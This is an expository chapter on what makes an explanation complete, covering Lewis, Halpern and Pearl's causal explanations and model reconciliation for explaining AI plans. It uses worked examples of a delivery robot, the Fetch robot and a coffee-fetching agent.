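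Peter Railton also gives laws a central place, but he doesn't treat partial explanations as failures. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), he imagines an "ideal explanatory text" for each event. It would contain a law-based account of every link in the causal network behind the event, including the mechanisms and the derivations of the laws, and it might be infinitely long. Nobody is expected to write the whole text, but scientists want to be able to write any part of it on request. An ordinary explanation gives information about this text, and the more uncertainty about the text it removes, the more it explains. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" mentions no law, but it does reveal a central feature of the text. Railton admits that his measure has some silly consequences, such as counting a remark about how many words the ideal text contains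 as very slightly explanatory.

Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The whole explanation would be the whole truth about that history, but nobody could know or convey all of it, so every explanation is partial. Being partial therefore can't be a defect in itself. An explanation can still be bad because it is false, says too little, repeats what the listener already knows, covers the wrong part of the history, or contains more than the listener can take in. Hempel had compared a vague causal claim to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which is worthless until someone finds the treasure. Lewis replies that causal information is more like treasure scattered over the sea bed by a shipwreck. Nobody will ever find all of it, but each coin is worth having and is a clue to where others are.

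Lewis seems right that there is no natural unit of explanation to complete. A Hempelian argument completes a set of causes that together were sufficient, but Lewis doesn't see that as an ideal, because the listener may care about different causes. Hempel's complaint still matters for agents, because a commander who hears a partial answer may act as if it settled the matter, and on Lewis's account there is no point at which an answer settles it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl found such a point by considering what the listener doesn't know.

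### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe the world with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine their values. Some variables are background factors, which an explanation cannot mention. A setting of all the background factors, called a situation here, fixes the values of all the other variables.

The simplest test of whether one thing caused another is whether the second would have happened without the first. This test fails if two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and either match alone would have burnt it down, since removing just one match would not have saved the forest. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow one to change other variables, within limits, before applying the test. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the first one's match would have made the difference, so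 it counts as a cause, and the second match counts as one for the same reason.

Let $\varphi$ be the fact to be explained and $\mathcal{K}$ the set of situations that the listener thinks possible. One or more facts, written $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$, are an explanation of $\varphi$ relative to $\mathcal{K}$ if they meet four conditions:

- **EX1.** $\varphi$ is true in every situation in $\mathcal{K}$. The listener already knows that it happened.
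- **EX2.** In every situation in $\mathcal{K}$ where $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ is true, it is a sufficient cause of $\varphi$. By this Halpern and Pearl mean that it passes their test for causes, though it may include superfluous facts.
- **EX3.** No smaller selection of the same facts satisfies EX2. This removes the superfluous ones.
- **EX4.** $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ is true in at least one situation in $\mathcal{K}$ and false in at least one. The listener neither knows it already nor has ruled it out.

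An explanation that meets all four conditions is complete by this standard. If the facts it states are true, they caused $\varphi$, whatever the truth about everything else the listener is unsure of. Completeness in this sense doesn't depend on how far back the explanation traces the causes.

A partial explanation meets the conditions only if one ignores some of the situations in $\mathcal{K}$. Let $\mathcal{K}_{\vec{X}=\vec{x},\varphi}$ be what is left of $\mathcal{K}$ after one removes the situations where the stated facts are true but did not cause $\varphi$. The goodness of the explanation is then

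$$\Pr(\mathcal{K}_{\vec{X}=\vec{x},\varphi} \mid \vec{X}=\vec{x})$$

An explanation's goodness is the probability that the stated facts caused $\varphi$, given that they are true. The probabilities are the listener's, conditional on $\varphi$ having happened. A complete explanation has a goodness of 1.

### A suntan and a television

Halpern and Pearl apply this to an example from Peter Gärdenfors. Victoria has a suntan, and the listener knows that she may have been to the Canary Islands, that it may have been sunny there, and that she may have been to a tanning salon. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" is a complete explanation of her tan. "She went to the Canary Islands" is only a partial one, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have got her tan from the salon. If the listener thinks it was sunny with probability 0.9, given that Victoria went and is tanned,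 then this partial explanation has a goodness of 0.9.

The 0.9 is the probability that a trip was sunny given that Victoria came back tanned. It can be higher than the overall chance of sun on such trips because the tan is itself evidence of sun. Suppose only half of these trips are sunny, and Victoria independently goes to a salon one time in nine. Out of 18 trips, she would come back tanned from the nine sunny ones and one of the cloudy ones, so the sun would account for nine of the ten tans. The trip would have a goodness of 0.9 even though half of these trips are not sunny.

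Goodness can also be high for facts that explain very little. If the listener thinks it just possible that a forest fire burned without oxygen, "there was oxygen" is an excellent partial explanation of the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore define a second measure, explanatory power, which uses the listener's probabilities from before she learned of $\varphi$. It is the probability, given the stated facts, that $\varphi$ would happen and that those facts would cause it. Oxygen has very little explanatory power because it is nearly always present and fires are rare. Victoria's trip has an explanatory power of 0.5 on the figures above. The two measures can rank explanations differently, and Halpern and Pearl give no rule for weighing them against each other or against the explanation's probability.

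Some events have no complete explanation even by this standard. For example, a television may have sound but no picture. The only cause the listener knows of is a faulty picture tube, but she also knows that the picture sometimes disappears for mysterious reasons when the tube is fine. "The tube is faulty" is not a complete explanation, because the mysterious factor might also be at work, and then there would be no picture whatever the state of the tube. In the suntan case, adding a fact about the weather could solve this problem, but no explanation can mention the mysterious factor because it belongs to the background. If the probability that this factor is also at work, given a faulty tube, is 0.1, then "the tube is faulty" has a goodness of 0.9 and is the best explanation available. So a partial explanation in Halpern and Pearl's sense need not be part of any complete one.

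### Why a robot refused a job

Suppose a delivery robot refuses a job if its battery is low and the charger is occupied, or if the dispatcher has cancelled the job. The listener knows this rule and that the robot refused. Five situations are consistent with what she knows, and the table gives the probability she assigns to each, as a number of refusals out of 100.

| Battery | Charger | Job | Refusals | Was a low battery a cause? |
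|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Occupied | Not cancelled | 36 | Yes |
| Low | Occupied | Cancelled | 4 | Yes |
| Low | Free | Cancelled | 10 | No |
| Not low | Occupied | Cancelled | 40 | Not applicable |
| Not low | Free | Cancelled | 10 | Not applicable |

The battery was low in 50 of these refusals. In 40 of them the charger was occupied, so the low battery was a cause. These 40 include the four in which the dispatcher had also cancelled, where the low battery is still a cause, just as each arsonist's match is a cause of the fire. In the other ten the charger was free, and the robot refused only because of the cancellation. "The battery was low" is therefore a partial explanation with a goodness of 40/50, or 0.8.

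"The battery was low and the charger was occupied" is complete, because these two facts caused the refusal in all 40 cases where both were true. Both facts are needed, because a low battery is not enough in the ten cases with a free charger, and an occupied charger is not enough in the 40 cases where the battery was not low. If the listener were certain that those last 40 cases never happen, "the charger was occupied" would be complete by itself, and mentioning the battery would violate the rule against superfluous facts.

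The figure of 0.8 applies if the listener learns only that the battery was low. A robot would more naturally say that it refused *because* the battery was low, which tells her more. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat "because" as a claim about the actual cause. In their version of the suntan example, Alice says she is tanned because she was in Rome, and Bob infers that it was sunny there, since being in Rome could not have tanned her otherwise. By the same reasoning, the listener can infer that the charger was occupied, so the shorter answer tells her everything the complete one would.

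This inference depends on her knowing the robot's rule and on the robot using "because" only for actual causes. If the robot used "because" for any true fact that seemed relevant, it would mislead her in one out of five low-battery refusals. Harding and colleagues conclude that the second, third and fourth of Halpern and Pearl's conditions don't belong in a definition of explanation. They would judge an explanation, whether or not it is minimal, by how much it helps the listener with the decisions she faces.

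### A complete explanation can be false

Suppose that the battery was low, the charger was occupied and nobody had cancelled the job. "The dispatcher cancelled the job" still meets all four of Halpern and Pearl's conditions. The listener thinks it possible but not certain, and it was a cause in all 64 refusals where it is true. So this false explanation is complete, while the true statement that the battery was low scores only 0.8.

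Halpern and Pearl's conditions refer only to what the listener thinks possible, so they don't require an explanation to be true. Halpern and Pearl point out that one can easily add this requirement by also specifying the actual situation. Leaving it out makes sense for someone listing hypotheses about a fault. An agent reporting on its own decision needs it, since otherwise the agent could choose whichever complete explanation made it look best.

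Even with that condition, the same refusal can have two complete explanations. In four cases out of 100, the dispatcher had cancelled the job and the robot also had a low battery and no free charger. Each reason is true, and each is complete without the other. Hempel calls such events overdetermined. His example is a copper rod that was both heated and stretched, either of which would explain why it got longer. But if the robot mentions only the cancellation, the listener may get the dispatcher to reinstate the job, and the robot will refuse it again.

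### What the listener already knows

A second listener, standing next to the charger, can see that it is occupied. For her, only the three situations with an occupied charger are possible, and the low battery was a cause in every one of them where the battery was low. "The battery was low" is therefore a complete explanation for her. Its goodness is 1 for her and 0.8 for the first listener, although the robot and its decision are the same.

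A third listener knows the rule, the state of the battery and the charger, and that nobody cancelled. No explanation meets the fourth condition for her, because she has nothing left to learn. Halpern and Pearl accept this consequence. When people discover a fact and say "that explains it", Halpern and Pearl count the fact as an explanation relative to what those people knew before the discovery.

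The fourth condition rules out explanations the listener already knows. This is awkward for an accident inquiry, which may want the causes on record even if everyone present knows them. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) makes the condition optional, so that an explanation the listener already knows still counts but is called "trivial". It also requires that bringing about the stated facts would produce $\varphi$ in every situation the listener thinks possible. The revised definition gives the same explanations of the robot's refusal as the earlier one.

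A complete explanation can include facts the listener already knows, as long as the explanation as a whole is new to her. In an example from Halpern and Pass, the listener knows that Suzy threw a rock at a bottle and that the bottle shattered. She doesn't know whether Billy threw a rock too or, if he did, whose rock hit first. "Billy threw" is not a complete explanation, because Suzy's rock may have hit before his. "Suzy threw and Billy threw" is complete, even though the listener already knew that Suzy threw.

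Sometimes the listener knows all the facts but not how they are connected. If she knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years, but not that asbestos causes lung cancer, she needs to be told about that link to understand his lung cancer. Halpern and Pearl extend their definition to such cases by letting an explanation include information about the causal model. Similarly, someone who can see that the battery is flat and the charger is busy might need to be told only the robot's rule.

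### Which variables the model names

Halpern and Pearl show that one can create an explanation by naming an unknown cause. If the television's mysterious factor becomes an ordinary variable in the model, then "the inexplicable cause was at work" explains the missing picture, although nobody has learned anything about televisions. They compare this to explaining strange events by gods, and to naming a cluster of symptoms and then using the name as a diagnosis. Making the factor an ordinary variable also lets one imagine it switched off when testing the tube, so "the tube is faulty" changes from a partial explanation, rated 0.9, to a complete one.

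The reverse can happen to the robot. If its programmer treats cancellations as part of the background, the four refusals that also involved a cancellation no longer count as caused by the battery and the charger, because one cannot imagine those cases without the cancellation. "The battery was low and the charger was occupied" falls to 36/40, or 0.9, and the refusal has no complete explanation. But if she replaces the battery and the charger with a single variable, "unable to charge", one short phrase becomes a complete explanation. Halpern and Pearl recommend this kind of merging for another purpose, to let "there was an arsonist" count as an explanation when nobody knows which arsonist it was.

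Goodness scores are therefore comparable only within one model, and an agent's designers could raise them without making its answers more informative. The rescue robot's goal memory had a similar weakness because it left out the energy figures. An explanation can also be complete under the causal model but wrong about the agent if that model differs from the program that makes the decisions.

### Finding the causes in a large model

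Naming more variables helps with these problems, but it makes explanations harder to compute. To check whether something was a cause, a program may have to try every combination of other variables that it could hold fixed, and the number of combinations doubles with each variable. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2013) notes that deciding whether something is an explanation is intractable in general, but proves that it is feasible for some restricted models, such as those where the relevant causal links form a tree and each variable has few values and few direct causes. The robot's refusal is such a case, but a decision by a robot with hundreds of interacting variables probably wouldn't be.

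*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full search by sampling. In its example, a bank checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing her sex alone would not have helped, since the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her for that. Changing her credit alone would not have helped either. But if one holds fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her sex gets her the loan, so her sex was the cause. The method randomly samples combinations of facts to change and facts to hold fixed, then averages the results into a graded score. In the paper's tests, it still found the right causes in models too large for an exact search. Sampling can miss a cause that only a rare combination would reveal,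 and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as the full search.

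## Explanations that are complete for a particular listener

Halpern and Pearl's explanations fill gaps in what a listener knows, but a listener can also be wrong. A commander who believes that radios still fail in the valley will think the robot's trip was a mistake until somebody corrects her. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of such corrections. The agent and the listener each have a model of the task, and the agent explains its plan by correcting the listener's model. The explanation is complete if no other plan then looks better to the listener, even if she is still wrong about many other things.

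Earlier planning systems mostly explained a plan using only their own model, an approach Chakraborti and colleagues call a soliloquy. A soliloquy can satisfy a programmer who knows the system well, but a listener with a different model may accept every sentence of it and still think there was a better plan.

### Plans, models and costs

A model of a task is a triple $\mathcal{M} = \langle D, I, G \rangle$. $D$ describes the available actions, including each action's preconditions (what must be true before the agent can take it), effects and cost. $I$ is the initial state and $G$ is the goal. A plan $\pi$ is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to a state where $G$ is true. Its cost $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan does not work in $\mathcal{M}$. A plan is optimal if its cost equals $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$, the lowest cost of any plan in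 $\mathcal{M}$.

Let $\mathcal{M}^R$ be the agent's model and $\mathcal{M}^H$ the listener's. Nobody has a planning model written out in her head, so $\mathcal{M}^H$ is really the agent's estimate of what she believes about the task. The agent's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in $\mathcal{M}^R$ but may not be in $\mathcal{M}^H$. An explanation is a set of corrections, each of which changes one item in $\mathcal{M}^H$, such as a precondition or a fact about the initial state, to agree with $\mathcal{M}^R$. If $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ is the listener's model after these corrections, the explanation is complete when

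$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

The corrections must agree with the agent's own model, which rules out deliberate falsehoods but not mistakes. If the agent's map is wrong and the listener's is right, a complete explanation will lead her to adopt the agent's mistake.

Since the goal is part of the model, the agent can correct a listener who is mistaken about what it is trying to achieve. But this method can't explain why the agent adopted that goal, because a plan is only optimal relative to a given goal.

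### A robot that tucks its arm

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate their definition with Fetch, a mobile robot that can topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised. It must therefore tuck its arm and crouch before it moves, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To deliver a block, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. We assume each of these four actions has a cost of 1.

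The listener thinks the robot can simply pick up the block, move and put it down, which is only three actions. Her model differs from the robot's in three ways, so there are three possible corrections:

- **Arm:** moving requires a tucked arm.
- **Torso:** moving requires a lowered torso.
- **Tucking:** tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

With so few differences, one can check every possible explanation by hand.

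| Corrections given | Cheapest plan in her model | Robot's plan in her model | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 actions | 4 actions | No |
| Arm | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso | 4 | Fails | No |
| Tucking | 3 | 4 | No |
| Arm, torso | 5 | Fails | No |
| Arm, tucking | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso, tucking | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three | 4 | 4 | Yes |

"Moving requires a tucked arm" is a complete explanation by itself. But suppose the listener later reads in the manual that moving also requires a lowered torso, which is true. She doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she now thinks the robot has to tuck and crouch separately. In her model, the best plan has five actions and the robot's plan would fail, so the robot's plan no longer makes sense to her, even though both facts she learned are true.

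Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this by giving the torso and tucking corrections instead. The robot's plan then remains optimal whatever else she learns about the robot's model. However, she would think that the robot could also have crouched in four actions without tucking its arm, so she might still wonder why it moved its arm. The arm and tucking corrections would tell her that the arm had to be tucked. They are just as short and just as stable, and under the definition the two pairs are equally good.

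### Requirements and types of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues assess explanations by four requirements:

- **Completeness:** the agent's plan is optimal in the listener's corrected model.
- **Conciseness:** the explanation contains few corrections, which makes it easier to take in.
- **Monotonicity:** the explanation is complete and remains so if the listener learns about any of the remaining differences.
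- **Computability:** the agent can find the explanation easily.

They then define several types of explanation. A *plan patch* corrects everything the listener has wrong about the actions in the plan. A *model patch* corrects every difference between the two models. A *minimally complete explanation* is the shortest complete one, and a *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest monotonic one. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, compare them as follows:

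| Type | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

A plan patch can fail when the listener is mistaken about something the agent did not do. Suppose a robot takes a long route because a corridor has collapsed, and the listener doesn't know this. The plan doesn't use the corridor, so the plan patch doesn't include the collapse, and she still thinks there is a shorter way. A plan patch can also include many corrections the listener doesn't need. In the Fetch example, it contains all three corrections, the same as the model patch, although one would be enough.

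### Searching for the shortest complete explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the agent searches through possible versions of the listener's model. Chakraborti and colleagues use A*, a standard search method, which here always continues from the version with the fewest corrections.

1. Put the listener's uncorrected model in a queue.
2. Take out the model with the fewest corrections and find the cheapest plan in it.
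3. If the agent's plan is equally cheap in that model, stop. The corrections made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, create a new model for each remaining correction by adding only that one. Put each new model in the queue, unless the search has already examined it, and return to step 2.

The search examines every model with one correction before any model with two, so the first explanation it finds is as short as possible. In the Fetch example, it finds that the uncorrected model has a three-action plan, creates three models with one correction each, and stops when it reaches the one with the arm correction.

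Chakraborti and colleagues speed up the search by first trying corrections that concern an action in the agent's plan or in the plan the listener currently expects. A correction that affects neither plan can't change which of them has the lower cost, so any successful explanation needs at least one that does.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from the agent's own model and putting the listener's errors back. It looks for the largest set of errors that can stay without ever making the plan look bad. In the Fetch example, putting back the error about tucking makes the robot's plan fail, so the search rejects every set that contains it. Either of the other two errors can stay, but if both do, the listener expects three actions again. The explanation therefore has to correct the tucking error and one of the other two.

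Rejecting whole groups of models this way saves a lot of work. Ten differences give 1,024 possible models, but on four problems the search examined only between 32 and 128 of them.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested their algorithms on four problems from each of three standard planning domains. They created the listener's model by randomly removing preconditions and effects from the agent's model.

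| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in model patch | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Corrections in plan patch | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Corrections in minimally monotonic explanation | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Corrections in minimally complete explanation | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Seconds to find minimally monotonic explanation | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |
| Seconds to find minimally complete explanation | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |

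In Rover, one or two well-chosen corrections were a complete explanation, while the plan patch had nine or ten corrections and was not guaranteed to be complete. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is complete in this sense. In Logistics, little could be left out because nearly every difference affected whether the plan looked best.

Search time grows steeply with the number of differences. On one BlocksWorld problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven, and 6,850 (almost two hours) with ten. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) placed the problem in the complexity class $\Sigma^p_2$, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The problem is hard partly because even checking a proposed explanation requires showing that the agent's plan is optimal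 in the corrected model.

Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing this check with quicker tests. These check whether the plan works in the corrected model, whether its cost has fallen or the plan the listener expected now fails, and whether each action contributes to the rest of the plan. The approximate explanations were the same length as the exact ones in BlocksWorld and Rover. But on two Logistics problems they had three corrections each, while the shortest complete explanation had five, so they can't have been complete.

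Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) say in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most work still relies on blind search, which examines models in order of size with no guidance about which corrections to try first. They turned the problem into a contest between two planners. The first chooses some corrections and carries out the agent's plan, and the second tries to show that the plan fails or that a shorter one exists. If the second can't do either, the corrections are a valid explanation.

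They compared this method with blind search on 100 problems, each with five random differences in the initial state. Both methods solved every problem within the 30-minute limit. Average times for each group of five problems ranged from 2 to 50 seconds for blind search and from 0.2 to 328 seconds for this method. Sreedharan and Bercher believe that blind search did so well because the shortest explanations averaged only 1 to 3.6 corrections. So the steep growth in search time may matter less in practice if a few corrections usually suffice, although random errors in a model may not resemble the errors people make.

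### How people explain plans

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people in a second paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In both studies, a robot worked inside a damaged building while a commander outside had an outdated map.

In the first study, students played the robot. They saw the robot's map, the commander's map and a plan, and marked changes on the commander's map to convince a teammate that the plan would work and was the best one. Each student explained 12 plans. Twelve students received only these instructions, and they usually corrected every difference between the maps. Another ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they usually produced minimally complete explanations. People can evidently find such explanations for simple maps, but the first group didn't choose them unprompted.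 Chakraborti and colleagues suggest this was because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

The students were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the plan or its cost with that of a specific alternative. Others left out corrections that the commander could work out from what the robot had already done. For example, if the robot has driven through a corridor, she can infer that the corridor was not blocked.

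In the second study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. They could also skip a map without penalty. The explanations were plan patches, model patches or minimally complete explanations, chosen at random.

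Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly, including by recognising when the plan patch could not prove that it was optimal. Most also agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. The paper doesn't include a comparison with people who judged the same plans without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations improved people's judgements. The maps may also have made the task unusually easy, since people can often see the shortest route on a map, unlike the cheapest way to run a warehouse.

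The second study also tested plans that already looked optimal on the participant's map. An agent that does what the listener expects doesn't need to explain itself, but its plan may have a higher cost. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that matched the participant's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

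### When the agent is unsure what the listener believes

So far the agent has known exactly what the listener believes, but it usually has to guess. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a robot that is unsure whether its commander thinks each of two paths is clear, that it can use its hands, and that it needs them to clear rubble. Each of these four features may or may not be in her model, so she could have any of 16 models.

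The robot can look for one explanation that works for all 16, which the book calls a conformant explanation. In this example, the explanation must include three corrections. The robot only has to check the two most extreme models. In the strictest model, every doubtful feature makes the task harder, so a plan that works there works in all of them. In the most permissive model, every doubtful feature makes the task easier. Any plan that works in another model also works in this one, so if no plan beats the robot's in this model, none does in the others.

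A conformant explanation is likely to include things the listener already knows. The commander in the example already knew that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble. The robot could avoid telling her this by first asking a question, such as whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, its plan is optimal in every model she could have, so it doesn't have to explain anything. The length of a complete explanation can therefore depend on both what the listener knows and what the agent knows about the listener.

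*On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes a dialogue for a robot that knows nothing about the listener's model. The robot proposes a plan with some corrections. The listener replies that she can't apply a correction, that the plan would fail, or that she has found a shorter plan. The robot then tries again, and the dialogue succeeds when she has no objections left. The robot no longer needs to guess her beliefs, but she has more work to do because she must find any better plan herself.

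An agent can also estimate the listener's beliefs from what she says in an argument. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents a method that starts by treating all her possible models as equally likely, then adjusts their probabilities after each argument according to how confident she is in it. In the paper's example, eight possible models each start with a probability of 0.125. The agent makes an argument that holds in two of them, and the listener rates her confidence in it at 0.6. The method converts this to a probability of 0.67, because people tend to understate high probabilities. The two models in which the argument holds then have a probability of about 0.335 each, and the other six about 0.055 each.

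To test the method, Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people to argue with an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue was suitable for a company event, and kept the data from 184. They report that the method estimated people's beliefs better than earlier methods did. But participants chose each reply from three ready-made counterarguments and ranked only four possible views of the venue. A robot in a real building would have to consider many more beliefs, including some that its programmers had not thought of.

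Some recent work avoids building a model of the listener. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect users of assistive robots to supply their whole mental model. Its robot uses a language model to infer the misunderstanding from the user's question. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) objects more generally that a model of the recipient's understanding would be an estimate nobody could verify. Its method combines reports from people and sensors into one account of the state of the task and gives that to the recipient.

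This objection applies to the definition of completeness as well as to the methods. An agent can prove that its plan is optimal in $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, but $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ is only the agent's estimate of the listener's corrected beliefs. If the estimate is wrong, a provably complete explanation may leave her as puzzled as before. With a model patch, the agent could give its whole model, which would be much longer but would cover every difference whatever she believed.

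### When the listener cannot find the best plan

Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the listener is as good at planning as the agent. A listener who has the correct model therefore needs no explanation of an optimal plan, because she would have found an equally good one herself.

Chess shows how strong this assumption is. Two players know the same rules and see the same board, so their models of the game are identical. If one makes a brilliant sacrifice that the other doesn't understand, a complete explanation by this standard contains no corrections, but the puzzled player still needs to see what would happen after the alternatives.

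The second user study provides some evidence that this matters even for simple maps. When the plan was already optimal on their own map and there was nothing to correct, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to a scoring system that encouraged caution and partly to the effort of working out the best route. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, likewise identifies people's limited ability to reason about plans, along with differences between models, as the root cause of the need for explanations.

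An agent can help such a listener by asking which plan she expected. The explanation then only has to show that the agent's plan is at least as good as that foil, which may take fewer corrections. The agent can also go through both plans and give their costs, so she doesn't have to compare them herself. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati suggest several such aids, including simplifying the task. They concede that researchers are still far from modeling how well a person can plan, so an agent can't yet predict which aids a given listener needs.

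Sometimes even the agent can't find the best plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with tasks that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a draining battery. Finding an optimal plan for such tasks is undecidable: no algorithm can do it in every case. The paper questions whether explanations need optimal plans. One could require only that the agent's plan be close to optimal, or that it be better than the listener's foil, but each would be a different standard of completeness.

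### Three standards of completeness

An explanation of an agent's decision can therefore be complete by at least three standards:

| Standard | An explanation is complete if | How it depends on the listener | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stored arguments | It contains every argument the agent built about the goal, with the attacks among them | It doesn't | Anything the agent took into account without building an argument |
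| Goodness of 1 | The stated facts, if true, caused the decision in every situation she thinks possible | Depends on what she is unsure about | Causes she already knows about |
| Optimal in the listener's model | No plan looks better to her after the corrections | Depends on what she believes, including her mistakes | Any mistake that doesn't make another plan look better |

The same answer can be complete by one of these standards and partial by another. Suppose someone asks the Fetch robot why it tucked its arm, and it answers that it can't move unless its arm is tucked. For the listener described above, this answer is complete in the model-reconciliation sense.

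Suppose the robot had decided by building arguments. One argument was that moving requires a tucked arm, so the robot should tuck its arm. Another was that moving requires a lowered torso, so it should also crouch. A third was that tucking the arm lowers the torso anyway, which defeats the argument for crouching. A complete explanation by the first standard would include all three arguments, so the robot's answer is only partial.

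By Halpern and Pearl's standard, the result depends on what else the listener thinks might have happened. Suppose she is unsure whether moving requires a tucked arm, and also thinks a human operator may have been steering the robot with its planner switched off, in which case the operator would have caused the tuck regardless of the requirement. If she thinks this has a 10% chance of being true, given that the requirement is real, the answer has a goodness of 0.9 and is again partial. Model reconciliation does not account for this possibility because it shows only that the plan was the best one, which can be true even if the robot tucked its arm for another reason. An explanation can therefore be complete in the model reconciliation sense without being faithful.

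If the listener is instead certain that moving does *not* require a tucked arm, the answer isn't an explanation by Halpern and Pearl's standard, because their fourth condition excludes anything she has ruled out. But model reconciliation is meant for listeners like her, whose false belief makes the robot's plan look wasteful.

An answer can also be complete for a listener without using anything from the agent's stored arguments. For example, the rescue robot's stored arguments about zone (2,6) contained only a reason to go there. Suppose the person who called from that zone agrees that the injured man came first, but thinks the robot had enough energy for both trips. The robot could tell her how much energy it had and how much each trip needed. She would then see that it could not have made both trips, and that taking the man to hospital was the best it could do.

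## How an agent selects the reasons it gives

An agent that can produce a complete explanation usually has to shorten it for the listener. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' partial explanations keep the accepted arguments and drop the rejected ones, regardless of what the listener asked. Other selection rules depend on the wording of the question, how much each reason counted, or what type of reason it is. An agent can also let the listener decide what else to hear by waiting for her to ask for more.

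### Collecting reasons from a goal-plan tree

Michael Winikoff's method in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* first collects all the reasons for an action, then removes those that the question makes irrelevant. It collects them from a goal-plan tree, which records the ways an agent can achieve a goal. The main goal is at the top, with subgoals below it and actions at the ends of the branches. At some branching points the agent must do everything below, while at others it chooses one option. An option may have a condition that must be true before the agent can choose it.

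In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three options:

- **The kitchen** has free but poor coffee. The agent needs a staff card, which can be its own or a colleague's.
- **Ann's office** has free and decent coffee, but Ann has to be there.
- **The shop** has good but expensive coffee.

The agent has money and its own card. A colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. Somebody then asks why it got its own card.

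To answer, the method needs the tree, the list of actions the agent took, and a record of which conditions were true. It collects three types of reason:

- **Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree. The method skips a goal if the agent achieved it by choosing one of several options, because the chosen option is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" tells the listener more than "I wanted coffee".
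- **Beliefs** include the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. The method drops a condition if an earlier step in the plan brought it about. For example, an agent has to be at the shop to pay there, but it has just walked there.
- **Valuings** are preferences for the chosen option over the available options that the agent passed over.

This gives six reasons for getting the card:

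1. The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It had its own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The method infers the two preferences from the agent's choices. If the agent did not take an available option, the method concludes that the agent preferred the one it took. An agent that chose at random would therefore report preferences too. The listener also doesn't learn why the agent preferred poor coffee to good coffee, although price is an obvious guess. Winikoff notes that a programmer could add each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree, which would let the agent explain its preferences.

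### Filtering by the question

Suppose a listener asks why the agent got its own card rather than a colleague's. Both actions belong to the plan for kitchen coffee and differ only in which card the agent chooses. The method removes the desires, conditions and choices above that choice. It also removes the conditions of earlier actions, because by asking about this action the listener implies that nothing before it surprised her. The two remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred that card to a colleague's.

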